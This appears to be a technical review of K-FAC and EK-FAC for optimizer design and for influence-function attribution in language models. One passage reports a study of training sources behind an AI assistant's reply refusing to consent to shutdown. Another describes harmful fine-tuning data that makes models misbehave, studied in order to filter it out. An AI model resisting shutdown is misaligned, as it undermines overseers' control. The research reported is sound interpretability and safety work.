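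Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same difficulty. The trainable weights in their attention mechanism are in linear layers, which apply the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word). Eschenhagen and colleagues gave two formulas for such layers. K-FAC-expand treats each token as a separate example, which suits next-token prediction, where every token has its own label. K-FAC-reduce averages the inputs and sums the output gradients over the sequence before forming the factors, which suits tasks with one label per sequence or image. The two performed about equally well in the training experiments, and K-FAC-reduce was generally faster. These formulas cover most modern architectures, but someone still has to implement them for each model, which isn't necessary with Adam.

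### Gradient noise and batch size

Accurate curvature is worth less when the gradient is noisy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed this with a noisy quadratic model. The loss is ½Σhᵢθᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature along direction i, and the gradient along that direction has noise with variance cᵢ/B for a batch of B examples. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by H^(−p), where H is the matrix of curvatures. Setting p = 0 gives SGD, and p = 1 gives the full inverse that K-FAC tries to approximate. With learning rate α, the expected loss along direction i approaches a floor of

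αcᵢhᵢ^(−p) / (2B(2 − αhᵢ^(1−p))),

and each step multiplies its distance from that floor by (1 − αhᵢ^(1−p))².

Zhang, Li and colleagues used 10,000 directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and set each noise variance cᵢ equal to the curvature. At a learning rate of α = 1 without preconditioning, it takes about 5,000 steps for the loss in the flattest direction to fall 63% of the way to its floor. With full preconditioning, it takes one step. But full preconditioning also amplifies the noise in flat directions, which raises the total floor from about 2.8/B to 5,000/B, where B is the batch size. Reaching their target loss of 0.01 at this learning rate would therefore require a batch of 500,000 examples. With a smaller batch, the learning rate has to fall, and much of the gain in speed disappears.

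The model therefore predicts that strong preconditioning helps most with large batches and raises the critical batch size, the point beyond which doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on five network architectures, tuning each optimizer separately at each batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, generally followed by Adam and then SGD with momentum. The difference was clearest for a small transformer. On some tasks, K-FAC saved steps even with the smallest batches. These experiments measured steps rather than time, so they don't show that K-FAC would have finished sooner.

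### Does K-FAC work because it approximates the natural gradient?

In *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, Benzing (2022) argued that K-FAC's success does not come from approximating the natural gradient. If it did, the exact natural gradient should do at least as well. Benzing computed exact steps for a Fisher matrix estimated from a limited sample of examples. This is feasible even for a large network because the sample size limits the matrix's rank, so inverting it only requires working with a much smaller matrix. K-FAC clearly outperformed these exact updates, even when it used the same sample of data, and even when the exact method also treated each layer separately.

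The explanation Benzing proposed involves K-FAC's practice of splitting the damping between A and G. Benzing found that K-FAC needs this split to perform well, and that the split makes its updates more like those of a simpler method, gradient descent on neurons. That method looks for a weight change ΔW that moves each layer output against its own gradient, so that ΔWa ≈ −ηg for every example, with step size η. The least-squares solution is proportional to

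VA⁻¹,

which is K-FAC's update without G⁻¹. In the earlier two-by-two example, it gives [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] where K-FAC gives [[2, −1], [−4, 8]]. *Eva* (2023) describes Benzing's optimizer, called FOOF, in the same way, as K-FAC with only the input factor. FOOF often matched or beat K-FAC while needing less computation. *Simple Linear Neuron Boosting* (2025) arrives at an equivalent update from boosting, a technique that fits a series of simple models to the remaining errors, and relates it to whitening each layer's inputs.

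Benzing's result is good evidence that K-FAC's speed doesn't prove its curvature matrix is accurate, but weaker evidence that accurate curvature is useless. The exact method may have performed worse because of its small sample. A Fisher matrix estimated from few examples has zero curvature in most directions, whereas A ⊗ G estimated from the same examples usually has nonzero curvature in far more of them.

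### Exact curvature in language models

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how well language models of 45 million and 150 million parameters train with nearly exact curvature and very large batches. Since the full GGN was too large to store, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its current weights, and the loss with a quadratic approximation. Minimizing the resulting function gives the Gauss-Newton step, which they approximated with many small Muon steps. They then used a line search on the real loss to decide how far to move; training was unstable without it. They compared this method with tuned AdamW, Muon and SOAP, and started every run after a short AdamW warm-up.

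The experiments on the 150-million-parameter model used batches so large that increasing them further would hardly reduce any method's step count. Gauss-Newton reached the target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP took 292 and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. A layerwise version of Gauss-Newton, which kept the exact curvature within each layer but ignored links between layers, took 78 steps. This supports K-FAC's choice to treat each layer separately, but it doesn't show how good the A ⊗ G approximation is, because the layerwise version did not use it.

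Gauss-Newton's reduction from 292 steps to 54 is not a usable speed-up. Each of its steps used 240 million tokens, which the inner Muon optimizer processed in batches of about 131,000, so one step contained about 1,800 consecutive Muon steps and the whole run nearly 100,000. The run used about 13 billion tokens, more than four times the 3 billion that a model of this size gets under the standard recipe. The implementation was also roughly 1.5 times slower than ordinary training, and with batches of up to 4 million tokens Gauss-Newton did about as well as SOAP. Abreu and colleagues present the results as a target for methods that need less computation.

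The study still partly answers Benzing by showing that nearly exact second-order updates can beat strong approximate methods by a wide margin, given enough data per step and a line search. Abreu and colleagues did not run K-FAC, so their results don't show how much of that margin it would capture.

### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, keeps one matrix for each side of the weight matrix, as K-FAC does. It builds them from the batch gradient V:

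L ← L + VVᵀ, R ← R + VᵀV, with update L^(−1/4) V R^(−1/4).

For a single example, V = gaᵀ, so VVᵀ is ggᵀ multiplied by the squared length of a. L therefore resembles K-FAC's G, and R resembles A. The resemblance is looser for a batch, because VVᵀ also contains products between different examples. Shampoo also computes its gradients from the training labels, while K-FAC uses labels drawn from the model. Shampoo started as an approximation to AdaGrad, which divides by the square root of its accumulated matrix. Splitting that matrix between two sides leaves a fourth root on each, whereas K-FAC uses the full inverse of both factors.

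SOAP computes the eigenvectors of L and R, rotates the gradient into those directions, runs AdamW there and rotates the result back. Adam then has a separate step size for each of these directions, which can mix many weights. This helps when a valley in the loss runs at an angle to the parameter axes.

Muon keeps no curvature history. It takes the momentum average of V, whose singular value decomposition is PΣQᵀ, and uses PQᵀ as the update. Σ holds the strength of each direction, so dropping it gives all directions equal strength. Muon approximates PQᵀ with a few repeated matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition. A simple version repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which takes a strength of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Without momentum, Muon's update is the same as Shampoo's would be if Shampoo used only the current gradient.

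| Method | Update from gradient V | Needs layer inputs and output gradients? | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Average of V over root of average V², entry by entry | No | 33.6 million |
| K-FAC | G⁻¹VA⁻¹ | Yes | 83.9 million |
| Shampoo | L^(−1/4)VR^(−1/4) | No | 83.9 million |
| SOAP | Adam's rule along the eigenvectors of L and R | No | 100.7 million |
| Muon | PQᵀ | No | 16.8 million |

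The counts for K-FAC and Shampoo include momentum and stored inverses. Muon needs half of Adam's memory, no inversion and no special formula for each layer type, but it discards some information. In the two-by-two example, V is [[3, 0], [0, 3]] and Muon's update is the identity matrix, whatever the correlation between the layer's inputs. NVIDIA lists added computation, numerical instability and communication between GPUs among the obstacles to using Muon and similar optimizers at scale.

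### Benchmarks with tuned baselines

The AlgoPerf competition gives the best evidence that matrix preconditioning can save wall-clock time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for eight tasks on fixed hardware, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. Entrants could not tailor their settings to a task, and each tuning study allowed only five trials. A distributed version of Shampoo won, taking on average 28% less time than the baseline, NAdamW, an Adam variant.

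Shampoo won because it was reliable across tasks. It was fastest on only two of the eight, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. Schedule-Free AdamW, which still scales each parameter separately, was only about 2% slower than Shampoo on average, although it succeeded on fewer tasks under the full rules. The results include no K-FAC entry, so they support preconditioning whole matrices in general but don't show where K-FAC would have ranked.

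*Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared optimizers on transformer language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, were 30% to 40% faster than well-tuned AdamW, measured in steps. Muon led at the standard amount of data per parameter, and SOAP overtook it at eight times that amount. In the accompanying paper, Wen and colleagues found that the advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, and that poorly tuned baselines had inflated many earlier claims.

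A 2026 benchmark based on NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, shows how easily this happens. According to Prime Intellect, which had coding agents compete on it, the model and data are fixed, and entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The aim is to reach a target loss in the fewest steps, with no time limit. In April 2026 the benchmark's repository had two baselines for Muon, the reference optimizer, which a *Leaderboard* built on the benchmark lists at 3,600 and 3,500 steps. The only difference is that the faster one's learning rate and weight decay are 25% higher. A new optimizer that needed 3,500 steps would look almost 3% better than Muon against the slower baseline, but no better against the faster one. And because the rules ignore time, even a real reduction in steps might not make training faster.

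### What large models use

Developers' technical reports show that Muon has moved beyond small benchmarks. Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon called MuonClip. Ordinary Muon had let some attention scores grow until training became unstable, so MuonClip shrinks the weights that produce those scores whenever the scores pass a threshold. Zhipu AI used Muon for most of the weights in the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5, but not for its word embeddings, biases or normalization weights. However, Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with AdamW, and DeepSeek also used AdamW for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

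These reports cover only models whose developers published their methods. OpenAI withheld the training method in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and developers of leading closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, so there is no reliable count of which optimizers trained the strongest models of late 2026. In September 2026, Zhang, Sun and Liu's *Beyond the Matrix Sign* still called AdamW the de facto standard and Muon a strong competitor.

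The same paper uses K-FAC's factors in a Muon-style optimizer. Muon takes the step D that most reduces a linear model of the loss, subject to a limit on the step's largest singular value. The paper's method, Quadratic Spectral Descent, keeps that limit but adds a curvature term built from GDA, the product of K-FAC's two factors with the step. It solves the resulting problem approximately with three Muon-like operations, starting from the previous step's solution, and never inverts A or G. On a model with 124 million parameters, each step took 6% longer than Muon's, but training reached the same loss in up to 8.49% less time. A gain of that size on a small model could easily disappear at larger scale, but it suggests that K-FAC's curvature estimate may be useful without the slow matrix inversions.

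### Where K-FAC is still chosen

In variational Monte Carlo, a method from quantum physics, a neural network can represent the wavefunction of a group of particles, and training lowers the system's energy. In 2020, Pfau and colleagues used K-FAC to train FermiNet, an influential network of this kind for atoms and molecules. Later work on similar networks also used K-FAC.

The Fisher matrix fits this problem unusually well. The probability p of finding the particles in a given arrangement is proportional to |ψ|². If O is the gradient of log|ψ| with respect to the parameters, then for a real-valued wavefunction

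F = 4E[(O − E[O])(O − E[O])ᵀ].

Physicists were already using this matrix, apart from the factor of 4, in an older method called stochastic reconfiguration. Training already draws samples from p, so estimating the true Fisher requires no extra labels.

These networks are also small compared with language models, so their Kronecker factors fit in memory. Computing the energy requires second derivatives with respect to the particle positions, which often takes so long that K-FAC's extra computation matters less. There is no separate test set, so a lower energy is a better answer once sampling error is accounted for.

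Precision matters because the quantities of interest are often small differences between large energies. For example, Li, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need to solve chiral superconductivity*, looked for paired particles using E(N) + E(N+2) − 2E(N+1), where E(N) is the lowest energy of N particles. Small errors in the three energies could hide the effect.

K-FAC has competition here too. In 2024 Goldshlager, Abrahamsen and Lin introduced SPRING, which avoids the Kronecker approximation by taking advantage of the fact that a batch usually has far fewer samples than the network has parameters. With tuned learning rates, it outperformed K-FAC on several small atoms and molecules.

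## Using K-FAC and EK-FAC to trace behaviour to training data

Developers often want to know which passages in a model's training data led to a particular answer. They can test a passage directly by removing it, retraining the model and seeing what changes, but this takes a full training run for every passage. An influence function estimates the result using the trained model, without retraining. This requires multiplying by an inverse curvature matrix, which K-FAC's factors make practical for large models.

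### The influence function

Let h be the average loss over N training examples, h_z the loss on one example z, and h_q the loss on a query q, such as a prompt and the answer the model gave. If z receives extra weight ε, the best parameters become

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes h(θ) + ε h_z(θ).

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇h + ε∇h_z = 0 at θ(ε) for every small ε. Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives Hθ′(0) + ∇h_z = 0, where H is the Hessian of h, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇h_z. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate −∇h_qᵀH⁻¹∇h_z. Dropping the minus sign gives the influence score,

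∇h_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇h_z,

which is positive if more weight on z makes the query's answer more likely. Setting ε to 1/N estimates the effect of adding another copy of z, and −1/N the effect of removing it.

The estimate is close in a one-parameter example. Suppose we fit a single number to 99 measurements by minimizing half the mean squared error. The best fit is their mean, say 10, and H is 1. If we add a measurement of 20, the formula predicts that the mean will rise by 10/99, or about 0.101, and it actually rises by 0.1.

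The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before it converges, and H can then have negative eigenvalues. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 analysis by Bae and colleagues that split the resulting error into five parts, the three largest of which came from these two violations.

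Bae and colleagues also found a question that the calculation answers better: how would the trained parameters change if we reduced the loss on z while penalising changes to the model's predictions on the training data and, with strength λ, movement of the parameters? The same derivation gives −(GGN + λI)⁻¹∇h_z, so the damped GGN is the right matrix for this question, not just a convenient replacement for H. For cross-entropy loss, it equals the damped Fisher, so K-FAC applies. However, the formula describes a small adjustment to a finished model. It cannot capture how a model trained from the start without z might have developed differently.

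### From K-FAC to EK-FAC

During training, K-FAC must keep updating its factors as the parameters change, and time spent on inversion delays later steps. An influence calculation uses one fixed set of parameters, so researchers can average A and G over many batches, decompose them once and reuse the results for every query. LiSSA, the older standard method, runs a separate iterative solver for each query, often for thousands of iterations that each take at least as long as computing a gradient. With K-FAC, applying the inverse curvature matrix to a new query's gradient takes only a few matrix multiplications. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with the result.

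The one-off calculation also leaves time for a more accurate approximation. EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018 as an optimizer, works as follows for each layer:

1. Estimate A and G as in K-FAC, and compute their eigenvectors, the columns of Q_A and Q_G.
2. Draw labels from the model's predictions, compute the weight gradient D for each example, and rotate it into the eigenvector directions with Q_GᵀDQ_A. Average the square of each entry over the examples to get a table of curvatures, Λ.
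3. Rotate the query gradient V in the same way, and divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus the damping λ.
4. Rotate the result back by multiplying by Q_G on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

K-FAC fills the same table by multiplying each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of G. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it derives all 16.8 million curvatures from 8,192 eigenvalues, while EK-FAC measures each curvature separately. In the earlier one-weight layer, EK-FAC recovers the true curvatures of 8 and 0, where K-FAC gave 4 both times. Adding λ in step 3 also makes the damping exact.

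EK-FAC still uses K-FAC's eigenvectors as its directions and stores one curvature value for each. It therefore ignores curvature that links two directions within a layer, as well as links between layers. Hong and colleagues note that these values are the best possible for the chosen directions, so any remaining error within a layer comes from the directions themselves.

The earlier two-by-two example shows how curvature changes an influence score. Let the training example's gradient be V = [[3, 0], [0, 3]], for which K-FAC gave U = [[2, −1], [−4, 8]]. Suppose there are two queries, one with a gradient of 1 for the first weight and the other with a gradient of 1 for the last weight, and both with 0 elsewhere. Without curvature, the training example's score is 3 for both queries. With curvature, the scores are 2 and 8, leaving out damping and constant factors. The second query's score is higher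 because the second output has less curvature.

A third query has a gradient of 1 for the weight from the first input to the second output and 0 for every other weight. Without curvature its score is 0, because the training example has no gradient for that weight. With curvature its score is −4, because the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so when the second input's weight moves, the first input's weight has to move the other way to limit the effect on other examples.

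### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier application of influence functions was to image models with 300 million. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and the influence score estimated how much a 512-token training passage raised the completion's log-probability. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and left out attention.

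A transformer layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, and the tokens in a passage are related. For a passage of T tokens, the curvature along a direction is T times that of a single token if the tokens' gradients are independent with zero mean, but T² times if the gradients are identical. Grosse and colleagues estimated A and G as if tokens were independent, but computed Λ from the full summed gradients, so the curvature along each direction includes the relations between tokens.

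EK-FAC made the inverse quick to compute, so most of the remaining work was in computing the training gradients. Doing this for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model again, and a simple search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which is fast but can exclude passages that are related in meaning and not in wording. The second processed many queries together. They multiplied each query gradient by the inverse and compressed the result to a rank-32 matrix. Hundreds of these fit in memory, so each training gradient could be computed once and compared with all of them. With this method they searched at least 10 million passages, still only a fraction of the training data.

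To test accuracy on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, they compared the scores with direct solutions of the local problem that Bae and colleagues had defined. EK-FAC was as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster over several queries, and both were more accurate than a dot product of gradients without curvature. The tests show that EK-FAC solves the local problem well, but they didn't check whether the local problem predicts the results of retraining, because that would have taken too much computation.

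Influence was spread over many passages. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For eight queries to the largest model, no single passage was estimated to multiply the completion's probability by e (about 2.7) or more. The models therefore did not seem to be copying typical answers from a few sources. For six famous passages or quotations, the top results contained the exact text, so the method could detect copying when it occurred.

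For larger models, the most influential training passages resembled the query more abstractly. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise unrelated. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene about a ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such replies probably imitate themes in the training data. They found no sign of sophisticated planning but could not rule it out, because planning ability might come from many passages that each have little influence.

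Word order had a surprisingly large effect on a training sentence's influence. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed the influence of differently worded training sentences. Rewordings kept their influence if Pfaff's name came last. If it came first, most of the influence disappeared, and deleting the rest of the fact made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. These results concern small changes to a finished model, and a full training run might still teach the fact from sentences that put the name first.

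Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruis's team found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues blamed approximation errors and incomplete convergence during fine-tuning. They also blamed the definition of influence, because a change in a model's parameters does not always produce a matching change in its behaviour. If the definition is the main problem, a better curvature matrix will not help much.

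### Does better curvature give better attributions?

Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained classifiers on 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they chose 100 random halves of the training data and retrained 50 times on each half to average out the randomness of training. They added up the influence scores for each half and measured how closely the ranking of these totals matched the ranking of the actual changes in the model's outputs.

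More accurate curvature gave better rankings. The Hessian and GGN did best, followed by the GGN without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much of the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC comes from each of the four simplifications. In each cell, the first number is the simplification's share of the curvature error, and the second is its share of the lost attribution quality.

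| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with the GGN | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvectors | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

In the eight-layer network, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error only at 10 and 100 epochs, and they were never the largest cause of lost attribution quality. In a one-layer network they were the largest cause, accounting for 46% of the loss. The eight-layer results therefore only partly support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that the eigenvalues cause most of both the error and the lost quality. EK-FAC's correction still recovered 18% to 39% of the lost quality in that network, a substantial gain for one extra pass over the data.

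Sindlinger and colleagues found almost no gain from the same correction in language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, and for a set of facts, they trained a second model on the same data without the relevant sentences. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. They checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. To focus on the pattern itself, they ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than a nearly identical incorrect one.

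One study compared K-FAC with TrackStar, which uses an empirical Fisher, and with a gradient similarity score that uses no curvature. K-FAC was the most consistent, coming first on all four grammatical patterns and close behind TrackStar on facts. The score without curvature was the weakest. For the models trained on the most data, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". The highest figure for facts was 35%. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives, where matching the pronoun is enough, and equalled the best influence method on one other pattern.

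These percentages understate how many results were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", but it counts as a miss. For facts, 66% of the top results from a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France. Some of these may have taught the model something about the answer. Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models could often work out an answer from other text.

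On the grammatical patterns, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9%, and their rankings were nearly identical. Several differences between the two studies could explain why the correction helped in only one of them. Hong and colleagues used no damping, so errors in small eigenvalues had their full effect. If the true curvature is 0.001 and K-FAC estimates 0.002, the undamped result is half what it should be. With damping of 0.1, it is only 1% too small. Sindlinger and colleagues used damping, compressed the gradients and scaled each one to the same length, which removes some of the size information that the correction improves.

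The studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues summed scores over about 800 examples to predict the result of retraining, so errors in the size of ordinary scores affected their results. Sindlinger and colleagues looked only at which sentences scored highest. Both found that curvature helps, but neither tested whether EK-FAC predicts the result of retraining a language model.

### Better solvers, losses and queries

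ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses EK-FAC's errors by using it inside an iterative solver for the damped GGN. Each iteration uses the GGN itself to measure how far the current answer is from solving the equation, then uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction. This can recover the links between layers that EK-FAC ignores. Ignoring these links caused nearly half of the lost quality in Hong and colleagues' longest training runs. Wang and colleagues report that ASTRA gives more accurate attributions than EK-FAC alone on several architectures. ASTRA must run iterations for every query, although EK-FAC reduces the number needed.

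Two 2026 papers obtained gains without improving the curvature matrix. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents were in its top 50. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query made EK-FAC's results worse.

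Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

The usual cross-entropy gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so a token that the model has learned well adds almost nothing to the document's score, even if it states the fact in question. Less relevant tokens that the model still predicts poorly can then dominate the score. The researchers removed the factor by using the loss −log[p/(1 − p)], and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens only. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The new loss also improved EK-FAC on a separate benchmark that involved retraining, with the curvature matrix unchanged.

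In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) kept EK-FAC for the curvature but replaced the query gradient with the gradient of the model's activity along an internal direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". They did this because a single answer contains particular words as well as the behaviour of interest, and ordinary influence scores are often highest for passages that share those words. They tested the method on models fine-tuned on data that was half harmless and half harmful. The harmful data, which included bad medical advice and insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the misbehaviour more with concept-based scores than with ordinary influence functions.

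For 1,000 training examples, the concept-based method took 1,170 seconds, about the same as an ordinary influence function. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the concept's direction, took 57 seconds and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. It uses neither gradients nor curvature, so EK-FAC may not be worth the extra time for filtering data by a known concept.
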